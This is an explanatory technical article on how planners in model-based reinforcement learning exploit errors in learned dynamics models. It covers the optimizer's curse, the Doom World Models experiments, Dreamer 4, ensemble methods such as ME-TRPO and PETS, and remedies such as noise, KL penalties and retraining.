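# Model exploitation when planning over learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning

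## How a planner comes to exploit the errors of a learned model

Model exploitation occurs in reinforcement learning when a planner chooses behaviour that scores well in a learned model because the model is wrong about it, and that behaviour then does worse in the real environment. A planner is any procedure that picks actions or a policy by how well they score in the model. Robotics researchers described the problem in the 1990s, and it has since occurred in both small models of a single machine and large neural networks. Its severity varies between systems. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi by searching a learned model, gets stronger the longer it searches. If search mainly found the model's errors, one would expect roughly the opposite.

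Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, say), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ a little below 1. Only about the next 1/(1−γ) steps then matter much, and this number of steps is called the effective horizon. When γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

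A model-free agent learns a policy directly from trial and error, without predicting what its environment will do. Model-based methods add a learned dynamics model, a function fitted to recorded experience that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. Their main attraction is that they can learn from fewer trials, which matters in robotics because every trial takes time and wears out parts. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares two sets of experiments in which robots learned to stack Lego blocks. Training took about ten minutes with the model-based method and a little over two hours with the model-free one.

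### Three ways of using a model

To simulate a plan, a learned model repeatedly takes its last prediction as its next input, producing a sequence of predicted states called a rollout. The sum of the rewards along the rollout is the plan's predicted return, while the true return is what the same plan earns in the environment. A planner has to choose by predicted return because the true return is available only after the plan is carried out.

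One way to choose actions is model predictive control (MPC). The agent searches for a good sequence of actions over some number of steps, executes only the first part, observes the actual state that results, and plans again from there. The simplest search method, random shooting, samples many sequences, scores each in the model and takes the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM) refines this by sampling a batch of sequences from a broad distribution, rolling each one out in the model, fitting a narrower distribution to the best-scoring few, and sampling again. After several rounds, the samples concentrate around a single high-scoring plan.

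A model can also stand in for the environment while a policy trains. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, traces this approach to Dyna, an algorithm by Richard Sutton that alternates between fitting the model, generating experience with it, and improving the policy on that experience. Each update moves the policy towards behaviour that the model scores higher, so training is also a search, but over the policy's parameters instead of a list of candidate action sequences.

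When the actions are few and discrete, as in board games, planners more often build a tree of possible futures and compare its branches. MuZero does this with Monte Carlo tree search.

### Where predictions go wrong

A model learns from the states and actions in its training data, but a planner can evaluate others. This difference is called distribution shift. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) illustrates it with a graph of a few observed transitions. Many different curves pass through all the points but differ elsewhere. A method that commits to one curve makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, and these appear just as certain as the good ones.

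The spread between those curves is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data removes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself, like the roll of a die, and remains however much data the agent gathers. If a model gives the die the right probabilities, a planner that maximises expected return has no error there to exploit. But a model with no data about some region can be wrong by a large amount in either direction.

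Even a model with good one-step predictions can become inaccurate over a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its error. This is called compounding error. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 0.01, and the dynamics amplify any existing error by 10% per step. After 50 steps the error is about 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error. If the dynamics instead shrink existing errors by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.1. The same one-step accuracy can therefore be ample for a stable system and useless for an unstable one. Ibarz and colleagues note that physical contact is a common trigger on robots, where predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a gripper touches something, even if the one-step error is small.

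Compounding error also causes its own distribution shift. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows this with a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets with small bullseyes moving back and forth across them. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so it cannot predict which way a bullseye will move, though it can predict everything else perfectly. A misplaced bullseye has a limited direct effect on the score, since a shot that hits a target but misses its bullseye still earns 10 of the possible 20 points. But it also gives an image that the real game would never produce, and the model has no training on such images. Its predictions get worse with each step, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. This model had the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its type, yet another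 model of the same type, with the same one-step errors on real images, recovered from its own errors and stayed useful for planning.

Shooter also shows that a model can make errors because its form rules out the right answer. These errors do not come from randomness or a lack of data, so more play of the same game would not help.

### Why choosing turns error into optimism

Plans tend to turn out worse than predicted because the planner chooses them for their high predicted returns, which favors plans the model is too optimistic about. Random model errors alone would not explain this bias, since they should make the model too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic.

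Write the predicted return of each plan as its true return plus an error, and let the planner take the plan with the highest prediction. Suppose there are N plans, all with the same true return, and that the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Every single prediction is unbiased. The winner, however, is by construction the plan with the largest error, and the expected size of the largest of N such draws is

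E[max] = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal and Φ its cumulative distribution. The formula is a special case of one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It gives about 1.5 for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000. The growth is slow, no faster than √(2 ln N), but it has no ceiling. A planner that searches harder gets a better-looking winner and a bigger disappointment.

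By Jensen's inequality, the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations, whether or not the errors are normally distributed. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect simulation optimization bias when policies train on a finite sample of randomised simulators. On average, the return of the best policy on the sample overstates the best return any policy can achieve across all the variations.

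Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler on why chosen projects tend to disappoint. Their main example has three options with standard normal errors. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the example's numbers after a reader found a mistake in the simulation, and the corrected effect was larger than first reported. The expected disappointment is 0.85 when the three options are equal and 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart, where the original paper had 0.22. It falls to 0.07 only when the values are three units apart.

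In the same table, when the options are one unit apart, the chooser still picks the best one 73% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With N equal plans, the planner loses nothing, since any other plan would have earned the same. Overestimating a plan's return makes the forecast wrong, but the planner behaves badly only if the errors are larger on the worse plans.

Distribution shift makes the model's errors larger for plans that don't resemble the training data. Suppose familiar plans have a true return of 1, and the model's errors in predicting their return have a standard deviation of 0.1. Unfamiliar plans have a true return of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. It is reasonable to assume that unfamiliar plans are worse in many control problems, because the data usually come from a controller that more or less works, and most other ways of driving a robot's joints make it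 fall.

With one plan of each kind, the planner picks wrongly when the unfamiliar plan's error exceeds the familiar plan's by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. More candidates make it worse:

| Plans of each kind | Chance of picking an unfamiliar plan | Average predicted return of the choice | Average true return of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 73% | 1.6 | 0.27 |
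| 100 | over 99.9% | 2.5 | 0.00 |

With 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar plans, the best familiar plan has a predicted return of about 1.25 and the best unfamiliar one about 2.5. The planner almost always picks the unfamiliar plan, which actually returns 0, even though any of the 100 familiar plans would have returned 1. Picking a plan at random would return 0.5 on average. The top and bottom rows differ only in the amount of search, not in the quality of the model.

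The effect can be smaller or larger in real planners than in this arithmetic. It can be smaller because a smooth model makes similar errors about similar plans, so a thousand candidates may count for only a few dozen independent draws. It can be larger because CEM and policy training move step by step towards higher scores, and so can reach an error that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Which of these matters more depends on the model and the task, so the toy numbers are best read as showing only the direction of the effect.

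### What new data can correct

Suppose the agent carries out its chosen plan, records what happened and refits the model. The plan was predicted to return 2.5 but returns 0, so the refitted model no longer favours it. The planner moves on to the next most overrated plan, which also fails. In the example with 100 plans of each kind, between ten and eleven unfamiliar plans on average have predictions above the best familiar one. If each trial corrects the prediction for only that plan, the agent tries all of these before settling on a familiar plan worth 1. It will need fewer trials if the model generalises from each failure to similar plans.

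Exploitation in this setting is partly self-correcting, because the planner goes where the model is too optimistic and collects data there. Ibarz and colleagues list this among their practical remedies as "data aggregation". Whenever the planner exploits an error, the robot gathers more real data and retrains the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) illustrates the process with a small demonstration. An agent must cross a plane divided by a wall, through one narrow gap with complicated winds. The simulator starts with data from a random policy. A critic, which looks for the simulator's deficiencies, finds errors in the gap. Later rounds of training concentrate there, and the final model reproduces the winds accurately.

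The correction works only on plans whose value the model overestimates. If the model underestimates an excellent plan, the planner never tries it, so no new data is collected to fix the error, which can last indefinitely. New data also doesn't help much when the model cannot represent the true dynamics, as in Shooter. Finally, each correction requires a real failure, which matters little in a video game but can be disastrous on a physical machine.

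In offline reinforcement learning, the agent gets a fixed dataset and cannot collect new observations from the environment. The prediction of 2.5 stands because no observation contradicts it. Training the model longer on the same data does not correct it in regions the data doesn't cover, and searching longer only raises N. A dataset that covers a very wide range of states and actions can prevent large errors, and Ibarz and colleagues report that planning works well on such data. But a fixed dataset cannot correct an error after a planner has found it. The remaining options are to keep the planner close to the data or to penalize plans for uncertainty.

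### From cart-poles to a set phrase

Researchers encountered the problem well before they had a settled name for it. Schneider wrote *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) with industrial plants in mind, where managers would like a faster response but can't risk accidents while the controller learns. In his test problem, the controller had to move a simulated cart to a target position as quickly as possible without dropping the pole balanced on it. The penalty for dropping the pole was a million.

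Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points from a simple, slow controller and computed the best policy on the assumption that the model was correct. The policy moved the cart safely from a distance of 12 units but crashed from further out. He attributed the crashes to the model's best path straying far from the pole angles and speeds in the data. He then had the planner average over the possible next states where the model was uncertain, instead of using a single prediction, so any real chance of dropping the pole added part of the enormous penalty to the expected cost. From a distance of 17, this cautious version never dropped the pole. Its first run was slow and had a cost of 12,393. Adding the data from each run made less caution necessary, and the cost fell to 7,114 on the second run and 6,270 on the third.

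*Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Christopher Atkeson, 1997) may contain the plainest early statement of the mechanism. Atkeson wrote that "planners amplify modeling error", because planning favors errors that lower the apparent cost of a trajectory. He added that planners that use a model's derivatives also magnify any noise in it. In his experiment, a robot arm had to swing a pendulum upright after a human demonstration. Copying the human motion failed, as did planning that strictly enforced the learned model and planning that ignored it. The arm succeeded on the third trial using a planner that could depart from the model's predictions for a penalty, along with fresh data after each attempt. The exact penalty mattered little between 100 and 100,000 in the units of his cost function.

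Deisenroth and Rasmussen cited *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Atkeson and Santamaría, 1997), along with papers by Schneider and Stefan Schaal, for what they called model bias, the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. They thought model bias was one reason few people used model-based methods to learn from scratch. Their algorithm, PILCO, represents the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for every prediction, with the variance growing away from the data. PILCO carries that variance through the whole rollout, improves the policy to lower the expected cost, runs the policy once on the real system, and refits the model. On a physical cart-pole, it learned to swing the pole up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience.

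The term "model exploitation" replaced "model bias", which describes a property of the method, and emphasises the planner's role. For the newer term, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. By 2020, Ibarz and colleagues were calling it a well-known challenge and describing it much as Atkeson had, as an optimiser finding the places where an imperfect model is "erroneously optimistic". The 2026 paper formalises the idea by comparing how pairs of policies rank in the model and in reality. Ha and Schmidhuber had encountered the problem with an agent they trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom.

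## An agent trained inside a learned copy of Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller to play a Doom scenario called Take Cover without letting it practise in the game itself. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player, who can only move left, move right or stand still, tries to stay alive. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

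### Three networks

They first recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. On these recordings they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, to turn each frame into a latent state of 64 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the next latent state from the current one, the action and the memory. It outputs a probability distribution, a mixture of five Gaussians. This suits a game in which a monster either fires or doesn't, since the average of those two futures would look like neither. The recurrent network also estimates the probability that the player has just died, and the simulated game ends when that exceeds 50%.

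The controller is a single linear layer with 1,088 weights, while the recurrent network has about 1.7 million. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search related to CEM. In each generation, they tested 64 controllers with 16 rollouts each, all inside the recurrent network.

A random policy survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the recordings contained little data on what happens after that, even though the search was meant to find players who last much longer.

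### Extinguished fireballs

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that had effects impossible in the real game. In some rollouts, its movements kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish.

Ha and Schmidhuber thought the controller's inputs made such tricks easier to find. The controller received the 64 numbers describing the frame and all 1,024 numbers in the recurrent network's memory. Inside the model, that memory is part of the game's state because it determines what the monsters do next. They compared this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The controller could learn which internal states come before a fireball and which movements steer the network away from them. In the real game, the controller still reads the network's memory, but changing that memory doesn't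 affect the monsters.

Hiding the memory would have hurt the controller's performance. In a separate car-racing experiment, a controller trained in the real environment scored 906 with the memory and 632 without it.

The rule for deciding when the player dies may also have been exploitable. Ha and Schmidhuber used the 50% cutoff because it was more stable than drawing deaths at random, but it lets a controller stay at a 40% predicted risk of death indefinitely without dying. They don't report whether any controller did this.

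Hand-written simulators have exploitable errors too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, puts the Doom case beside one in which hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes through a quirk of the physics engine. Programmers can often patch a quirk like that once they see it, but the Doom model has no separate rule for fireballs that anyone could correct.

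### Making the model noisier

The remedy was a temperature setting, τ, that controls how random the simulation is. The recurrent network gives each Gaussian in its mixture a weight π and a variance σ². The simulation then samples from a mixture with weights proportional to π^(1/τ) and variances τσ². A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely outcome, while higher values make rare outcomes more common and add noise to every outcome.

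Suppose the network gives a 10% weight to a future where a monster fires and 90% to one where it doesn't. At a temperature of 0.1, the chance of firing falls to about one in 3.5 billion. At 0.5 it is 1.2%, and at 1.15 it rises to 13%.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games each. The ± figures show the spread between games:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
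|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | none | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had nearly perfect scores in the model and did no better than random play in the real game. This is the most striking gap in the table, but the result at a temperature of 1 is a clearer example of exploitation. At 0.10, the monsters fail to fire whatever the controller does, so almost any policy gets a perfect score and the search has no basis for choosing between policies. The monsters do fire at a temperature of 1, and the controller still scores 277 steps higher in the model than in the real game.

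Most of the improvement came from keeping the model's own randomness. Raising the temperature from 0.50 to 1.00 increased the real score by 672 steps, and the extra noise at 1.15 added another 224. The second gain is about three standard errors, so luck in the 100 test games probably doesn't explain it. Luck in training could still matter, since the table appears to describe one controller per temperature. The best score was well above the public leaderboard's top score of 820.

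Noise probably helps because tricks like extinguishing a fireball need particular movements in particular internal states, and random jumps disrupt the sequence, while dodging still works when a fireball wobbles. With too much noise, the simulated player sometimes dies however well it plays, and it is hard to tell good controllers from lucky ones during the search. The controller trained at a noise setting of 1.30 had a lower average in the real game than the one trained at 1.15, but its results were much more consistent.

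The temperature has to be chosen by testing in the real game, however. The score in the model falls steadily as the temperature rises, so choosing by predicted return would select 0.10, which gave the worst controller. A close match between the model score and the real score does not identify the best setting either. The two are closest at 1.30, where the added difficulty happens to cancel the remaining overestimation.

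Temperature also adds noise everywhere, including where the model is accurate. PILCO's predictions, by contrast, become less certain away from the data, and later methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that uncertainty estimates like PILCO's help but do not fully solve the problem.

### Dreamer 4

Ha and Schmidhuber expected recordings of random play to be enough only for simple tasks. For harder ones, they proposed alternating real play with retraining, much as Dyna does. The Dreamer agents, a series led by Danijar Hafner, work this way. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, using 100 million steps of real play. DayDreamer, described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), applied the method to physical robots.

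Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, returned to training an agent without letting it play the real game. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play. Its model has two billion parameters and predicts compressed video frames from mouse and keyboard actions. After training the model, they trained a policy to imitate the human players and a reward network to recognise completed tasks such as mining iron. They then improved the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts inside the model.

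Several parts of the design limit exploitation. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to the imitation policy it started from. The learning rule uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a greatly overrated outcome affects the policy no more than a slightly overrated one. The main network also stays frozen during this phase, so the policy cannot change the model.

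Hafner and colleagues trained the imitation policy on recordings in which players completed one of the tasks. As another precaution, they left these recordings out of the dynamics training at this stage, "to avoid optimistic generations". A dynamics model trained mostly on successes could learn to predict that attempts usually succeed.

They tested the agent in 1,000 real hour-long games. Training inside the model raised the agent's success rate at making an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The agent found a diamond in 0.7% of games, while the imitation policy never found one. Success rates on easier steps barely changed, and the rate for making a stone pickaxe rose only from 89.4% to 90.1%.

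So the policy learned something in the model that carried over to the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover Dreamer 4, attributes this to a powerful model and a large, diverse dataset, which together make the model accurate enough for training purely in imagination. The test results are good evidence that exploitation did not cancel out the gains, but they don't measure how much exploitation occurred. Measuring that would require the finished policy's success rate inside the model, which Hafner and colleagues do not report. They also compare the agent only before and after this training, so the contribution of each safeguard is unknown.

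The learned model had errors that an agent could exploit. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, but the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time. The reward network can also be wrong. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats this as a separate source of error in the return, one that would remain even if the dynamics were perfect.

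### A collapse that was invisible inside the model

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured exploitation by testing a policy in the real game after every training update. The game is a battle arena in which two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes. Kieto trained the policy only in a learned model, on rollouts of 1,400 steps, compared with the 15 to 20 typical of earlier Dreamer agents.

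At first the policy improved to about 30 wins in 60 real games, but within four to six more updates it was winning between zero and eight. During this collapse, reward inside the model was only weakly correlated with real wins (r = 0.23), and none of the other quantities Kieto tracked there correlated much more strongly. Deaths and kills in the real game fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for safely gathering experience points, and dying was also penalized, so avoiding fights looked like a good strategy.

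A KL penalty similar to Dreamer 4's prevented the collapse when it penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point. Removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates but did not prevent it. Each variant was trained only once, but the results are some evidence that the KL penalty has a real effect in Dreamer 4 too.

The model also needed new data. It predicted the right number of falling towers on its original recordings, but 1.79 times the real number in games played by the trained policy. Retraining the model on that policy's games reduced this ratio to 1.16. To measure the effect on play, Kieto trained policies from the same starting point in the old and the retrained model, keeping each model fixed. The starting policy had won 53% of real games. Policies trained further in the retrained model won 58.2%, while those trained further in the old model won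 49.0%, so the old model, if anything, made them slightly worse.

With retraining and a KL penalty towards the best policy so far, the full system won 70.2% of its games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the game's built-in opponent also wins none when it plays against itself. World-VLA-Loop, a system for robot policies, retrains its model on the updated policy's behaviour for the same reason, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Kieto's method used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy, so it is of little use where real trials are expensive or dangerous.

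### Repairing a model from preferences

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, looked for a way to correct a model without new trials. People who can't demonstrate a task can often still see that an object has passed through a wall, so in RENEW a judge compares two simulated transitions and picks the more realistic one. The judge has to choose by realism because a judge who chose by success might prefer an agent that reached the exit of a maze by walking through its walls.

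The answers train the dynamics model directly. If ℓ(A) is the log-probability that the model gives to transition A, then the model's probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

Training raises the probability of the answers given, which shifts probability from unrealistic transitions to realistic ones. Since most transitions are already right, RENEW's questions more often cover situations where the three models in an ensemble disagree.

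In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, evenly spread questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. But on two simple control tasks with continuous states, evenly spread questions did better than RENEW in one of the two settings tested. Preferences are also a weak signal, since learning a model from scratch took around a million of them to reach errors comparable to those from 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions.

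The judge in all these experiments was a program that knew the true dynamics, so it is unknown how well the method works with human judges. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not train a policy in the repaired models. They measured prediction error and ensemble disagreement instead, and assumed that lowering these reduces exploitation. That is plausible, but average accuracy can be misleading. In 20-by-20 mazes, the repaired model still got about one transition in twenty wrong, and a single false gap in a wall can give a planner a shortcut that does not exist.

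## PETS and planning with an ensemble of models

An ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, adds uncertainty more selectively than the temperature setting in the Doom model. Plentiful data constrain the models to make nearly the same predictions. Where data are scarce, their predictions tend to diverge, and a plan that depends on one model's mistake will usually score worse under the others.

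### ME-TRPO

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, began by training a policy inside a single neural network model, collecting real data and refitting the model between rounds, much as Dyna does. On a simulated swimming robot, rounds of policy training raised the predicted return but lowered the true return. The usual precautions against overfitting, such as holding back some data for validation, did not solve this. Such checks test whether a model predicts well on data like its training data, and the policy was moving away from that data.

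ME-TRPO trains several networks on the same data, differing only in their random initial weights and the order in which they receive the data. At each step of a rollout, it picks one network at random to predict the next state, so the policy cannot rely on any single network's error for long. It improves the policy with TRPO, an existing algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. After every five updates, ME-TRPO tests the policy in each network separately. Once the policy improves in fewer than 70% of them, ME-TRPO allows a few more updates in case performance recovers, then resumes collecting real data.

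On six simulated robots, including a humanoid, ME-TRPO matched model-free methods with about 100 times less data. Kurutach and colleagues compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks and found that returns kept improving as networks were added. The gains were largest for the two-legged half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant, which have dynamics that are harder to learn. But training was slow, taking about 110 hours for the Ant on one graphics processor. Fitting the networks took most of the time in these experiments.

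How the algorithm combined the predictions also mattered. With five networks, using the mean or median prediction did not stop the exploitation, and on the half-cheetah the true return fell late in training. A mean prediction is still a single fixed model with errors that a policy can learn to exploit. It can also hide disagreement between the networks. If one network predicts that a robot falls to the left and another that it falls to the right, the mean may be a robot standing upright. Keeping the same network for a whole rollout worked less reliably than switching networks at every step.

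In another test, they decided when to stop each round of policy training based on the true return, which is normally unavailable. This did worse than using the ensemble because it was too cautious, so the policy explored too little and the models got poorer data. Some exploitation is apparently worth tolerating when the agent can collect new data afterwards.

### How PETS chooses an action

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) applied ensembles to model predictive control. Their algorithm, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), has no policy network and replans at every step.

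Each model in PETS is a neural network that predicts a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the next state. If the actual value turns out to be s′, the training loss for that number is

(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ².

The first term penalizes errors more heavily when the predicted variance is small, and the second penalizes large variances. If the squared error in some situation averages v, the loss is lowest when σ² = v, so the network learns how large its errors typically are on the training data. This is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. However, the loss doesn't constrain the variance away from the training data, and Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes collapsed to zero there or grew towards infinity. They therefore kept it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data.

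To capture epistemic uncertainty, PETS trains five of these networks, each on its own bootstrap sample. Each sample contains N transitions drawn at random with replacement from the N recorded, so it leaves out about 37% of them and repeats some of the others.

To score a sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by drawing a next state from one network's Gaussian. Chua and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the network. In TS1, a particle uses a randomly chosen network at every step, as in ME-TRPO. In TS∞, it keeps the same network for the whole plan.

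Suppose each network misjudges a robot's movement by its own constant amount, typically 0.01 per step. After 25 steps, the TS∞ particles differ by about 0.25, because each network's error adds up. The TS1 particles differ by only about 0.05, because switching networks cancels much of the error. TS∞ also makes it possible to separate aleatoric uncertainty (the variance among particles from the same network) from epistemic uncertainty (the variance between the networks' averages).

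A plan's score is its total predicted reward, averaged over the 20 particles. CEM searches for the plan with the highest score. After each trial, PETS retrains the networks on all the data collected so far.

### Results and ablations

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on a cart-pole, two tasks with a simulated robot arm, and the half-cheetah. Within 100 trials on each task, PETS reached the level at which PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, stopped improving. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a more efficient model-free algorithm. A method that, like PILCO, uses Gaussian processes did slightly better on the cart-pole but required too much computation for the other tasks.

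The learning curves in this comparison show the best return so far in each run, averaged over ten runs. Such a curve can never fall, so it doesn't show when a bad trial follows a good one. The results are therefore good evidence that PETS finds effective behaviour quickly, but weaker evidence that it rarely exploits its models during training.

Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of model. The ensemble of Gaussian networks did best on every task except cart-pole. A single Gaussian network came second overall, an ensemble of deterministic networks third, and a single deterministic network last. So predicting a variance seems to have helped at least as much as using an ensemble.

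This is surprising, because the standard versions of these simulated tasks are deterministic and have no aleatoric uncertainty to capture. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, suggest that the variance helps because its lower limit keeps some noise in every prediction, which makes errors harder to exploit. If they are right, PETS succeeds partly for the same reason that higher temperatures helped in Doom. In their own experiments, deterministic ensembles did as well as Gaussian ones once the models were trained to reduce errors over several predicted steps.

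The choice between TS1, TS∞ and simpler ways of propagating the particles made only a small difference. Particles did help when the plans were too long. Performance on the half-cheetah dropped without them, because the planner gave as much weight to distant predictions as to near ones. When particles were used, the predicted states had usually spread out so much by the end of a long plan that the later rewards hardly depended on the actions, and so barely affected which actions the planner chose.

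Later work cast doubt on how much of the improvement requires an ensemble. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) noticed that PETS makes only five passes through the data after each trial. When they trained a single Gaussian network for 100 passes or more, it did almost as well as PETS in the early trials. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) considers methods that train a value function on model-generated data. It proposes that ensembles help these methods by making the value function smoother, so that a small error in a predicted state causes only a small error in the estimated value. In its experiments, enforcing smoothness directly allowed a single model to outperform an ensemble.

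### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging over models reduces the optimizer's curse, but only for errors that the models do not share. As calculated earlier, one model with standard normal errors overestimates the best-looking of 100 equally good plans by about 2.5. If five such models have independent errors, the standard deviation of their average error is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the overestimate falls to about 1.1. If all five have the same errors, the overestimate stays at about 2.5.

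Real ensembles are probably somewhere in between. The networks have the same architecture and training method, and their bootstrap samples come from the same recordings. If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, the standard deviation of the average over K models is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the winning error only from 2.5 to 1.9. Using 20 models reduces it to 1.8, and adding more cannot bring it below about 1.77.

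The effect on behaviour can be much larger than you would expect from these numbers. In the earlier example with 100 familiar plans worth 1 and 100 unfamiliar plans worth 0, a planner with one model almost always picked an unfamiliar plan. With five independent models, it picks one about 48% of the time. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it picks one more than 99% of the time, so the ensemble gives almost no protection.

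PETS maximises the average predicted reward and does not penalise disagreement between models. Suppose all five models predict a reward of 10 for one plan. For a second plan, four models predict 5 and the fifth predicts 40. PETS chooses the second plan because its average is 12, even though four of the five models predict that it will earn half as much as the first.

Disagreement among the models does lower a plan's score when some possible outcomes are bad enough, as dropping the pole was for Schneider's controller. On the half-cheetah, where the reward is mostly forward speed, overestimates and underestimates of equal size cancel out. Two later methods for offline learning, MOPO and MOReL, subtract an explicit penalty for uncertainty. Such a penalty can help without solving the problem. On a navigation task in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), penalising disagreement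 among five predictors raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%, while a different check raised it to 76%.

The predicted uncertainty can also be too large or too small. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) adjusted a model's probabilities to match how often the predicted events occurred, so that an event predicted with 90% probability should happen about nine times in ten. On the half-cheetah task, their agent needed 50% fewer samples than the leading method of the time. But probabilities that match the frequencies in recorded data may still be wrong for the unusual plans a planner finds.

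### A ball through the bottom of a cup

Lutter and colleagues compared ensembles with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. They recorded 500 episodes on each of five simulated tasks, using a model-free agent at five stages of its training, so the data ranged from random movements to near-optimal ones. They trained models on these fixed datasets, then planned with CEM in either the learned models or the simulator. Any difference in performance therefore came from the learned models.

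On four of the tasks, planning with the best ensembles earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. Larger ensembles did better, but adding networks beyond five helped little. A single network did not fail completely. With deterministic networks, using an ensemble instead of a single network doubled the reward on the task of catching a ball in a cup and raised it by at most 20% on the other three.

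Planners using the learned models still often overestimated their future reward, while planners using the simulator rarely did. In the ball-and-cup game, a common failure was a plan to move the ball into the cup through the bottom of the cup. The models had learned that the ball and the cup collide, and they predicted the collisions correctly for ordinary action sequences, but the planner found unusual sequences for which they predicted no collision.

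All five networks may have shared this error. A collision changes the ball's motion abruptly, and neural networks tend to smooth out such changes, so networks trained on the same data could all leave gaps in similar places. Lutter and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but found that tasks with contact between two moving bodies were more prone to exploitation.

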